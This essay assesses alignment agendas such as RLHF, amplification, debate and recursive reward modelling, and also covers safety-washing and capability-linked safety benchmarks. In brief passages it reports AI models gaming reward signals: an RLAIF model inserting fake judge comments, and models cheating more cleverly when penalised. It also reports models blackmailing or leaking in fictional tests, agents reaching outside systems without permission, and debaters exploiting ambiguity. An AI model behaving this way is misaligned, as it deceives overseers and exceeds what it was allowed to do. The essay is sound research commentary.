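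Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had no RLHF and behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially unviable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself more than other models without RLHF did.

Ngo sides with Habryka and cites InstructGPT's win over a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. However, he wrongly says OpenAI had trained the larger model on demonstrations. The fairer figure is InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against a model that did have that training. This shows that RLHF produced better answers, but not that people would have ignored a ChatGPT without it.

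Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Habryka had been counting all AI spending, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, while Habryka's guess was nearer eight to sixteen weeks. These estimates cover the whole effect of ChatGPT, only part of which was due to RLHF, and they predate most of the boom that followed. In the first nine months of 2025, AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth, according to figures Ngo cites.

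A delay is worth more if people would have used the time well. Christiano thought that a week's delay in 2018 would have been worth little because so few people were working to reduce the risks. He also argued that holding back would create an "overhang", in which unused opportunities accumulate and later progress is faster and more abrupt. Ngo thinks safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up almost everything that AI development depends on. Marks finds most of Christiano's retrospective convincing but agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked now. A commenter defended them, arguing that if AI reaches a dangerous level sooner, less hardware will be available at that point, so progress after that will be slower.

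Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he doesn't rest his case on the amount of harm. When a commenter objected that the size of the harm should matter, another suggested the narrower criticism that people who promised to advance alignment more than capabilities lose credibility if they mostly did the opposite, whatever the overall effect. Ngo agreed, and said his main concern was that people had rationalised what they already wanted to do. He may be right, but people can have poor reasons for working on a method that turns out to be good.

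A commenter mentioned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had praised OpenAI's RLHF research when it came out. Yudkowsky had actually praised a follow-up paper on summarisation, because the researchers realised that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and measured how much. Ngo said this moved him a bit away from thinking that RLHF had gone predictably badly, and wrote that perhaps it was "a reasonable bet at the time".

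### Whether amplification can work in principle

Yudkowsky was much less impressed by amplification. He objected that the proposal hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between sub-agents, the copies of the model that work on parts of a question. Ngo broadly agrees with this objection.

Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that even if every copy means well, the team as a whole may not, because no copy understands all of the work. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The whole system can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order a meal they would like, because they don't know what the messages mean. Similarly, a copy's good intentions can only guide the parts of the work it understands.

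He asked how such a team could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. Suppose each copy works for one day, starts with only arithmetic and understands algebra by the evening. The copies might carry out the steps of a larger program that could invent the method, but they wouldn't know what the program was doing or whether its ends were good. The payment change is a milder case, since neither edit looks harmful to a copy that sees only one of them.

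Christiano answered that he had never assumed a team of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, systems become misaligned because of some particular pressure. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them without adding any. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far difficult thinking can be split up, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which they expected different results.

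Yudkowsky also questioned the role of imitation. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but he thought that only a superintelligence could produce one, and that this superintelligence would already be dangerous. A less exact imitation might not be trustworthy. For example, people can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but they may not notice that it also transmits phone signals.

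Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic. His approach also relied on two methods that nobody had developed, one to help overseers detect hidden side effects and one to find situations where a model was likely to behave badly. He said that if someone convinced him that either method was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

Yudkowsky identified serious gaps, but he didn't show that nothing could fill them. Christiano invited criticism of his own approach in *Prize for probable problems*. He already knew of plenty of possible problems, so he said a convincing argument would have to show that one of them defeats every potential solution. This is a fair standard for the claim that amplification can't work in principle, but a single unsolved problem may be reason enough not to rely on it.

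Christiano himself became less hopeful about amplification, though he had no such proof. Around the time he left OpenAI in 2021, he recalled that until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018, he believed it needed more fundamental additions.

One reason was that tasks like translation require a model to learn from a huge amount of data. A team could study each half of the data separately, but the summaries that justify the final answer might be too large for the model to memorise and might take too much computation to recreate for every question. He also thought amplification and debate probably couldn't handle very large trees of subquestions, because of problems such as obfuscated arguments.

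Christiano then returned to theoretical research. He said explicitly that he didn't do so because amplification had failed, though someone could easily cite the move as an admission that it had. He wanted a method that works even in the worst case, while Irving, who was less worried about these problems, wanted one that was good enough in practice. The same evidence could therefore count as a failure for Christiano but not for Irving.

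### Whether researchers abandoned the proposals

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) criticises most of the field. It opens with the story of a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth had hoped that alignment research would settle on a shared paradigm and then progress much faster, but now calls that hope "basically dead".

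In one of Wentworth's examples, Alice spends a few months working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realises she has made no headway, and switches to AI governance. Bob spends the same time on debate. He produces some small results and feels he is making progress, but Wentworth thinks Alice has learned more.

One reply called this far too confident about debate. Theory can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but the commenter didn't think anyone had done this for debate. A problem can also be hard in general but easy in some cases. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every set of cities, for example, but some restricted versions of the problem are easy. The commenter favoured a "hodge-podge" of partial methods good enough to align an early AI researcher, and pointed out that people who considered debate hopeless would never have run the experiments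 that gave encouraging results. An organiser of one of the few conferences that Wentworth praised also thought blanket dismissals were silly and called research on debate vitally important.

Combining partial methods helps only if they fail on different cases, as with models that vote on an answer. Three checks that each miss 20% of hidden flaws will together miss only 0.8% if their mistakes are independent, but three AI graders built from the same model could easily miss the same flaws.

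In a 2026 online discussion of alignment ideas that researchers had more or less abandoned, one commenter defended a related proposal called market making. They said it was no more abandoned than amplification or debate, but also that researchers were finding it hard to get any of these techniques to work.

The discussion also showed that an idea can seem abandoned when developers use something like it under another name. One item on the list was the quantiliser, a system that starts from a range of reasonably safe actions and only partly optimises among them, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. A commenter pointed out that RLHF often does almost the same thing. Developers penalise the model for moving too far from the original text-predicting model, because without the penalty its writing becomes incoherent. This protection can weaken if they train in several stages and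 measure each change only from the previous stage. Still, a critic who searched company papers for the word "quantiliser" could wrongly conclude that nobody had tried anything like it.

Debate and amplification may also have had a slow start because early language models were too small. In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano said that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked very well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. He had expected debate and splitting up questions to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument that his early RLHF work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for larger models. If the models were too small, the early disappointments are weaker evidence against the methods. But supporters should say in advance how capable a model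 needs to be, or they could explain away any future failure in the same way.

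## When an alignment label becomes safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work as a greater contribution to AI safety than it is. A writer on an online forum coined the word in 2022, modelling it on "greenwashing". The writer's first example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which spent little on a two-acre butterfly reserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The writer's example of safety-washing was a new AI company that wanted to train models to use every software interface. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence", apparently because the work would involve collecting feedback about people's preferences.

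The writer also thought greenwashing can do some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care. A misleading label therefore doesn't prove the work behind it is worthless, or that anyone lied.

A later post, *Beware safety-washing*, defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. For example, a company might pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or publicise a safety team that has little power. The post lists four harms. Terms lose their meaning, so people lose track of what matters. Some people work for or fund a company that they would otherwise have avoided. Others feel safer than they should and prepare less. A company that already gets credit for safety also has less reason to do expensive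 safety work.

Safety-washing could damage an alignment agenda most by weakening companies' incentive to carry it out. If customers believe that a product uses debate just because its agents compare answers, the company gains little by training models to argue against each other before a weaker judge, as actual debate requires.

### Error, optimism and loose usage

A label is safety-washing if it leads readers to expect safety that the evidence doesn't support, whatever the writer's motive. A method's name can imply five claims, and readers come to believe the one about safety because of evidence for one of the others.

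Yew and Judge (2025) make a similar distinction in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They write that whether an argument is a pretext can depend on the speaker's motives, while washing can depend on whether the words exaggerate or hide a practice's real effects. Outsiders can often check the effects but rarely the motives. *Beware safety-washing* mentions four kinds of people who safety-wash: the ignorant, the well-meaning who stretch a point, those who spin the truth and those who lie. The same sentence would mislead readers equally whichever of them published it.

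An honest mistake is not safety-washing. Suppose a company reports that a new method halves deception, and another laboratory later finds a fault in the test. The claim matched the evidence when the company made it, but it becomes safety-washing if the company keeps repeating it after learning about the fault.

Optimism isn't safety-washing either, as long as readers can recognise it. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, readers could see that this was a goal. Whether loose usage misleads people depends on the audience. An engineer can call a tool "scalable oversight" among colleagues who know how it works without misleading anyone, but the same phrase in a sales brochure might mislead customers.

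By this standard, OpenAI's code reviewer isn't a clear case of safety-washing. It addresses the problem that "scalable oversight" refers to, and the talk that used the label also included a warning that developers might rely on the tool too much. Deep Cogito's "alignment strategy" comes much closer, because the company supported the phrase with capability benchmarks. The company may believe the claim, but readers have no evidence for it.

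### How closely safety scores follow capability

Test results can mislead people as easily as names can. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a company can train a larger model, see its safety score rise, and announce progress on safety.

To check this, they first gave each model a capability score. They took results from 12 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most from model to model. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models (models before post-training).

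Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no consistent relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth are swapped, the correlation is 90%.

Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The table gives some results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

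| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
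| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. On others, such as sycophancy, more capable models did worse. A low or negative correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, but it means a company probably can't improve its score just by building a more capable model.

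The correlations may be high because the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training. The base models provide a partial check on this explanation, because they haven't been through post-training. Among them, the correlation with capability was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

GPQA and QuALITY are on the list because researchers use them in scalable oversight experiments. The correlations show that a higher GPQA score isn't evidence of better oversight by itself. But they don't justify Ren and colleagues' conclusion that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable. A debate experiment needs questions that the judge can't answer alone, so one would expect more capable models to do better on them, but the experiment measures whether the judge picks the right answer more often with a debate than without one.

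### Capability gains that make a system safer

A more capable model is sometimes safer. A model that knows more medicine should recommend fewer dangerous doses. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives more general examples, such as an agent that causes fewer unintended consequences because it understands the world better, or one that avoids irreversible actions because it plans further ahead.

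Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves many safety properties but point out that it makes others worse. A more capable model could be safer for a patient and more dangerous in the hands of someone trying to make a pathogen. Its developer can truthfully say that it recommends fewer dangerous doses. But the developer would mislead people if it credited its safety research with a gain that came from a larger model, or implied that the overall risk must have fallen.

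Similar studies have since covered newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, including 26 released after October 2024. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks for the same property, though the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The overall findings held for both older and newer models.

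BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. In one study, accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. A company that reports a higher BBQ score may therefore have improved its model's reasoning without making it less biased.

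However, more capable models don't always behave more safely. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on agent tasks. Models that scored higher on knowledge tended to do better at a simulated retail job (correlation +0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40 models.

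Models with similar knowledge can also differ greatly in safety. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large scored 47% and 44% on GPQA, but their safety scores on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, were 0.78 and 0.24 out of 1. Wang and colleagues found that safety scores varied between developers even after they adjusted for knowledge, but they can't say what caused this.

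### The equal-capability test

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers measure how much a safety method improves the safety goal and how much it improves general capability. An unintended increase in capability is a "capabilities externality". The charge that alignment work sped up AI describes the same effect on a larger scale.

The same idea applies to training methods with alignment names. In the equal-capability test, a reader asks whether the method would improve oversight if the model were no more capable than before.

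For example, suppose a company's coding model writes 100 changes, 20 of them seriously flawed. Reviewers catch 12 of the flawed changes and miss 8. The company then introduces a training method that it calls scalable oversight. The new model writes only 10 flawed changes, and reviewers catch 5 and miss 5. The product is safer because fewer flawed changes get through, but reviewers now catch only 50% of the flawed changes, down from 60%. The improvement came entirely from the model making fewer mistakes, not from better oversight.

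This matters when the company gives the model harder work. If the model again produces 20 flawed changes per 100 and reviewers still catch only half, 10 will get through, more than at the start.

The remaining flaws could be harder to spot, so the reviewers may not have become any worse. The company could test this by planting the same flaws in the same code and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with and without the new method. If the method changes how the model itself behaves, the company could train two copies of one model, using the method on only one, and check whether one copy hides more of its mistakes at points where both do equally well on ordinary tasks.

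Some work from earlier sections does well on this test. The CriticGPT experiments compared people's reviews of the same code with and without the critic, so the improvement can't have come from better code. The models in Google DeepMind's debate experiment differed in accuracy by two points, but that is unlikely to explain why only the RLAIF model learned to insert fake comments from the judge. Deep Cogito hasn't published a comparison of this kind.

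Ren and colleagues doubt that rules about holding the model constant will last. Researchers who studied image recognition on corrupted pictures once used measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers moved away from them. When a benchmark becomes popular, people want higher scores, and building a more capable model is an easy way to get them. Ren and colleagues would prefer measures that control for capability by design.

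*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes such a measure for oversight. It starts with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore be right just as often without overseeing anything, and would do even better with a more capable AI.

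Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0, because lying works as well as telling the truth.

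In a small experiment with 100 questions and one judge model, debate scored highest of the methods tested. The measure is limited because researchers have to know the right answers and assume that a model instructed to lie behaves like one that lies without being told to.

### How OpenAI's public language changed

Safety-washing might also show up in a company's vocabulary over many years. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025, along with some of its research publications. On the website, "alignment" hardly appeared until 2019 and rose to 57 mentions in 2022. "Safety" and related words reached 687 mentions in 2024, and "risk" reached 386. "Ethics" and related words never had more than seven mentions in a year.

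OpenAI also reclassified some of its posts. It originally tagged its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* as "Safety & Alignment", but now tags it only as "Safety".

Wilfley and colleagues see significant ethics-washing in these results. The counts show that OpenAI talks about safety far more than ethics, but they less clearly show washing, because a company that rarely mentions ethics isn't using the word to make itself look good. The yearly totals also depend on how much OpenAI published, so they may exaggerate the change in emphasis.

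OpenAI's use of a word can also change over time. In 2017 and 2018 it often wrote about "policy", usually in the technical sense of the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. Later the word more often referred to governance and rules of use. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by looking at the surrounding phrases. A count of "alignment" could similarly combine research on superintelligence with training a chatbot to follow content rules. To show that OpenAI was safety-washing, someone would have to compare what it said with what it did, which the researchers leave to future work.

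### How safety practices can steer regulation

Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can help companies avoid binding laws, even if the techniques work. Companies describe tests of their models as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. But they also call the science of testing too new for strict legislation. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this newness as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when he wrote about a proposed California law.

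A person can consistently believe that a test is useful to the engineers who run it and too unreliable to write into law. The argument therefore shows that companies benefit from describing testing in this way, but not that the description is false. Their position has also changed since. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that Amodei said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

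Alignment names can mislead officials. According to Yew and Judge, documents from the European Parliament's archive unit said that Constitutional AI "ensures" that an AI follows constitutional rules, and described a system as designed in "compliance" with the method. This wording makes the method sound like a legal safeguard, although a company wrote the principles and an AI model did the grading. Anthropic may not have intended this reading, but an official who relied on it could decide that the system needed less human oversight.

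### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Misleading claims about safety can also break consumer protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Keith reported that the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation.

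About two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that they covered some marketing materials. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

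The FTC inquiry followed a series of incidents in which AI agents accessed outside systems without permission. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what happened. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* says that the investigation covers misleading claims about product safety or capabilities. The inquiry doesn't seem to focus on the names of training methods.

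Under the FTC's usual standard, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

Most uses of alignment names would probably not meet this standard. A research paper that misuses the word "debate" reaches mainly specialists, and few people will buy a product because of it. A slogan like "safest path to general intelligence" may be too vague to prove false.

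A company would be at greater risk if it attached the label to a specific promise. Suppose it sells an assistant to hospitals and says that its "scalable oversight" lets doctors verify every recommendation. If an AI grader did all the checking during training, and nobody tested whether doctors could spot the assistant's mistakes, the company would have no reasonable basis for the claim. It wouldn't help much to point out that some researchers also apply the term to AI graders, because the hospitals bought the product on the promise about their doctors.

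## How to score an alignment agenda fairly

A misleading label is weak evidence about the agenda it came from, so judging the agenda requires deciding which other evidence counts and how much. Philosophers and psychologists have studied similar judgements about scientific theories and medical decisions, and some of their findings apply here.

### Progressive and degenerating research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) thought people should judge a whole research programme over time rather than judge each theory separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he held that a programme has a "hard core" of central claims that researchers protect. Around it they build a "protective belt" of extra assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its expected path, a follower of Newton keeps the laws of motion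 and looks for another body whose gravity might explain the change.

This could excuse almost any failure, so Lakatos added a condition. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their predictions keep failing. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When the revolution happened in Russia instead, Marxists came up with an explanation afterwards.

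A prediction counts in a programme's favour only if it is surprising, meaning that it does not follow from a rival programme or from conventional wisdom. The verdict on a programme can change, because a degenerating programme sometimes recovers.

Debate fits this account fairly well. Its hard core is the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and its protective belt is the rules of the game. When dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous statements, researchers changed the rules. That change earned no credit by itself, because it repaired a failure they had just seen. Prover-estimator debate earned some credit because it came with a new theorem. Google DeepMind's training experiment earned more because debate prevented a kind of cheating that appeared under RLAIF, debate's obvious rival.

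But an alignment agenda is also a plan for building something. A bridge can be excellent even if its design predicts nothing surprising, so scoring an agenda fairly takes more than Lakatos's questions.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave a probability to each of four outcomes. Students who hadn't been told the result gave a British victory 33.8% on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff told another group, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won. They gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% from students who hadn't been told the result.

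The supposed result also changed which facts seemed important. In a parallel version, students rated how relevant it was that British officers had learned caution after their defeats. The average rating was 5.78 out of 7 among those who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* records one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failed ones. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, repeated a second experiment in which Fischhoff had asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result.

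Outcome bias is a different mistake, in which people judge a decision by its result even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor operated. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 if the man recovered and −0.05 if he died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

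The earlier study had only 20 students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, tested 692 people and found the same bias towards judging decisions by their outcomes. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed it, so believing this does little to prevent the bias.

Outcome bias and hindsight bias can both distort the history of an agenda. Suppose a laboratory spent 2020 testing debate on small language models and learned little. Someone looking back might call the year a waste because it produced nothing, which is outcome bias, and say the models were obviously too small, which is hindsight bias. Christiano expected interesting results from models of that size, so the problem can't have been obvious to everyone.

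### Six questions

A fair score needs to separate what people knew from what they learned later, and an agenda's own contribution from everything else that happened. These six questions do most of that work:

1. What did the proposers predict, and when?
2. Did companies use the method?
3. Did they use it because of the proposal?
4. Did its distinctive mechanism do the work?
5. Does it help where unaided people fail?
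6. What did it cost, compared with what would have happened otherwise?

The question about predictions comes from Lakatos and Fischhoff. A forum commenter who wanted audits of a different set of forecasts suggested checking what people claimed beforehand, how specific their claims were, and whether other communities were saying the same thing. The last check is Lakatos's test of surprise.

The questions about use, cause and mechanism come from the arguments over vindication and failure, where people often answer one and assume the rest.

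It matters whether a method helps where unaided people fail, because that was the agendas' purpose. One LessWrong commenter would judge alignment ideas mainly in this way, by asking whether the problems people described are on their way to being solved, because in the commenter's view people writing about alignment rarely made predictions. That is a sensible fallback, although descriptions of a problem can change as much as predictions do.

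A fair score weighs an agenda's benefits against the researchers' time it takes and any harm it does by speeding up AI. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises the worry that scalable oversight work is "more like capabilities research". People often explain the need for this work with the example of an AI chief executive, which the post argues nobody should be trying to build. If better oversight mainly let companies hand such jobs to AI sooner, that would count against the agenda.

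### A forecast from 2023

When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, Wei Dai asked whether the company still planned to pursue ideas like debate and amplification. The reply was yes, with a "best guess" that scalable oversight, by creating very precise training signals, would do "a lot of the heavy lifting" in aligning AI systems that could do alignment research at roughly human level.

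Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that reply, which appears in the Alignment Forum's *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*. His role makes it unusually good evidence of what a leading supporter expected, but it is still hard to score. Leike didn't say how much counts as "a lot", or by when. He also expected other methods, such as automated interpretability (using AI to study the inside of models), to be core parts of the plan.

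A podcast interview from later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), helps a little. In it, Leike divided the automated researcher's work into ordinary machine learning engineering, such as running experiments, and everything else that alignment needs, including deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

By 2026 Anthropic's agents were running experiments by themselves, but their results were scored against an answer key. That year Leike credited standard post-training for better-behaved models. In a post about the agents, he wrote that progress on scalable oversight "would let" them work on fuzzier problems, so he evidently didn't think it had done so yet. The forecast hasn't come true so far, but it has no deadline, so nobody can say it has failed.

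In the same comment, Leike wrote that there had never been good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely. If they fail on vastly superhuman systems, it would therefore be unfair to accuse him of inventing that limit afterwards. Christiano agreed in the same discussion that debate and amplification probably wouldn't scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress.

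Christiano also criticized the reasons for optimism that Leike gave in a blog post. Some were successes that Christiano had strongly expected, so, in line with Lakatos's point about surprise, they didn't make him any more hopeful, and Leike hadn't listed the corresponding disappointments.

OpenAI's four-year deadline for aligning superintelligence falls in July 2027. One commenter reported hearing from someone inside OpenAI that the real goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. When the deadline arrives, supporters may want to score the agenda against this easier goal, while critics may hold it to the harder one. It should be scored against the published goal, because that is the one OpenAI asked everyone to believe.

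Critics' forecasts deserve the same treatment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, warned that punishing a model whenever people detect some otherwise effective behaviour causes deception. He gets some credit, since Christiano now reports that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Another critic predicted that if the race between companies didn't stop, everyone would die once someone launched a smart enough AI, but nobody could score that forecast in time to use the result.

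### The complaint that people revised the problem

In 2023, a LessWrong commenter complained that people were playing down what they had assumed about alignment a few years earlier. The commenter's main example was a 2019 blog post in which Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov explained that a household robot rewarded only for cleaning may break things its owner cares about, because it is easy to forget to include those things in the reward.

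The commenter imagined that, between 2024 and 2029, somebody builds a robot that cleans a room well, breaks no vases and lets people switch it off. On a plain reading of the 2019 post, the builder would have solved a substantial part of the problem. But the commenter expected many people to reply that they had never thought this was the hard part.

Some people hadn't thought so. Another commenter found an earlier remark by Abram Demski, who had warned that methods that stop today's systems from breaking vases but fail for very intelligent ones could make matters worse. Shah also replied, advising against reading too much into papers and posts for machine learning audiences, since their authors often couldn't give their real motives. He had heard of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by the safety of artificial general intelligence,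 which the reviewer didn't believe in.

The complaint is therefore fair to some researchers and unfair to others, and the only way to tell which is to check their old writing. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* attempts this check for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, by collecting what people there wrote about how hard it would be to get an AI to identify what humans value. It also distinguishes two easily confused claims, that an AI understands human values and that people can use it to judge outcomes. An AI could understand human values perfectly well and still lie or stay silent.

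Christiano responded to the complaint by listing his own mistakes. In a 2015 post, he had correctly expected agents built from language models to work well, but he had overestimated the importance of splitting tasks into parts. A model could often do just as well by putting all its reasoning in one long text. He thought this made the more elaborate amplification schemes look harder to achieve but also less necessary.

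He had also expected reinforcement learning to use most of the computation in training, and in 2023 he said he had been wrong. After reasoning models appeared, someone asked whether he had been less wrong than he thought. A score, like a prediction, therefore needs a date, and it should stay on record when a later score replaces it.

This way of scoring also prevents a needless argument about scalable oversight. A robot that cleans an office without hiding the mess under the rug would count as progress on the 2016 problem, but not on the harder 2018 problem. People can give credit for that progress without denying that the harder problem existed or treating it as the only one.

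### Scores for the three proposals

The scores in the table are based on public evidence as of December 2026. "Unknown" means this evidence isn't enough to answer the question. So that the same four marks can be used for every question, the first becomes whether an important early expectation came true, and the last becomes whether the benefits were worth the cost.

| Question | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
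|---|---|---|---|
| Did an early expectation come true? | No: splitting tasks mattered less than Christiano expected | Partly: opponents expose some lies, but not obfuscated arguments | Partly: assistants help people find some flaws |
| Did a company use it in a product? | Unknown: Deep Cogito uses the name without describing the mechanism | Unknown: no company has said so | Partly: OpenAI's code reviewer resembles the first step |
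| Did the proposal cause that use? | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: the link is plausible, but the product is an obvious one |
| Did the mechanism do the work? | Partly: on toy tasks | Yes: in one controlled experiment | Unknown: there is no public test of a second step |
| Does it help where unaided people fail? | Unknown: a program replaced the person in the 2018 tests | Partly: human judges improved a little | No: a critic didn't help with hard contest problems |
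| Was it worth the cost? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Several of these marks are debatable. Christiano's mistake about splitting tasks hurts amplification more than recursive reward modelling, though it might seem to count equally against both. Leike explains in his comments that agents in recursive reward modelling don't split up their tasks. People and their assistants split only the evaluation.

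The mark for cause is "partly". There is good evidence that CriticGPT descends from the 2018 proposal, but a company whose engineers can't keep up with AI-written code would probably have built an AI reviewer even if nobody had proposed recursive reward modelling.

Debate's "yes" is based on a single experiment with mathematics problems. It was the right kind of experiment, though, because the researchers compared debate to the same training without the critic.

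The "no" for recursive reward modelling is the harshest mark in the table. The rule is to score the test that came closest to the hard case, which here used difficult programming problems and an early version of the critic. Debate's human judges had an easier job, choosing between two statements about an unfamiliar subject. A more generous scorer could change the mark to "partly" because CriticGPT helped people find ordinary bugs.

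### How the ranking depends on what counts most

Proposals can be ranked by their total points, with 2 for each "yes", 1 for each "partly" and 0 for each "no". An "unknown" could be worth anything from 0 to 2, so each proposal gets a range. The lower end counts only the points that public evidence supports, and the upper end counts every unknown as a "yes".

| What counts most | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
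|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions equally | 1–9 | 4–10 | 3–7 |
| Product use (counts three times) | 1–13 | 4–14 | 5–9 |
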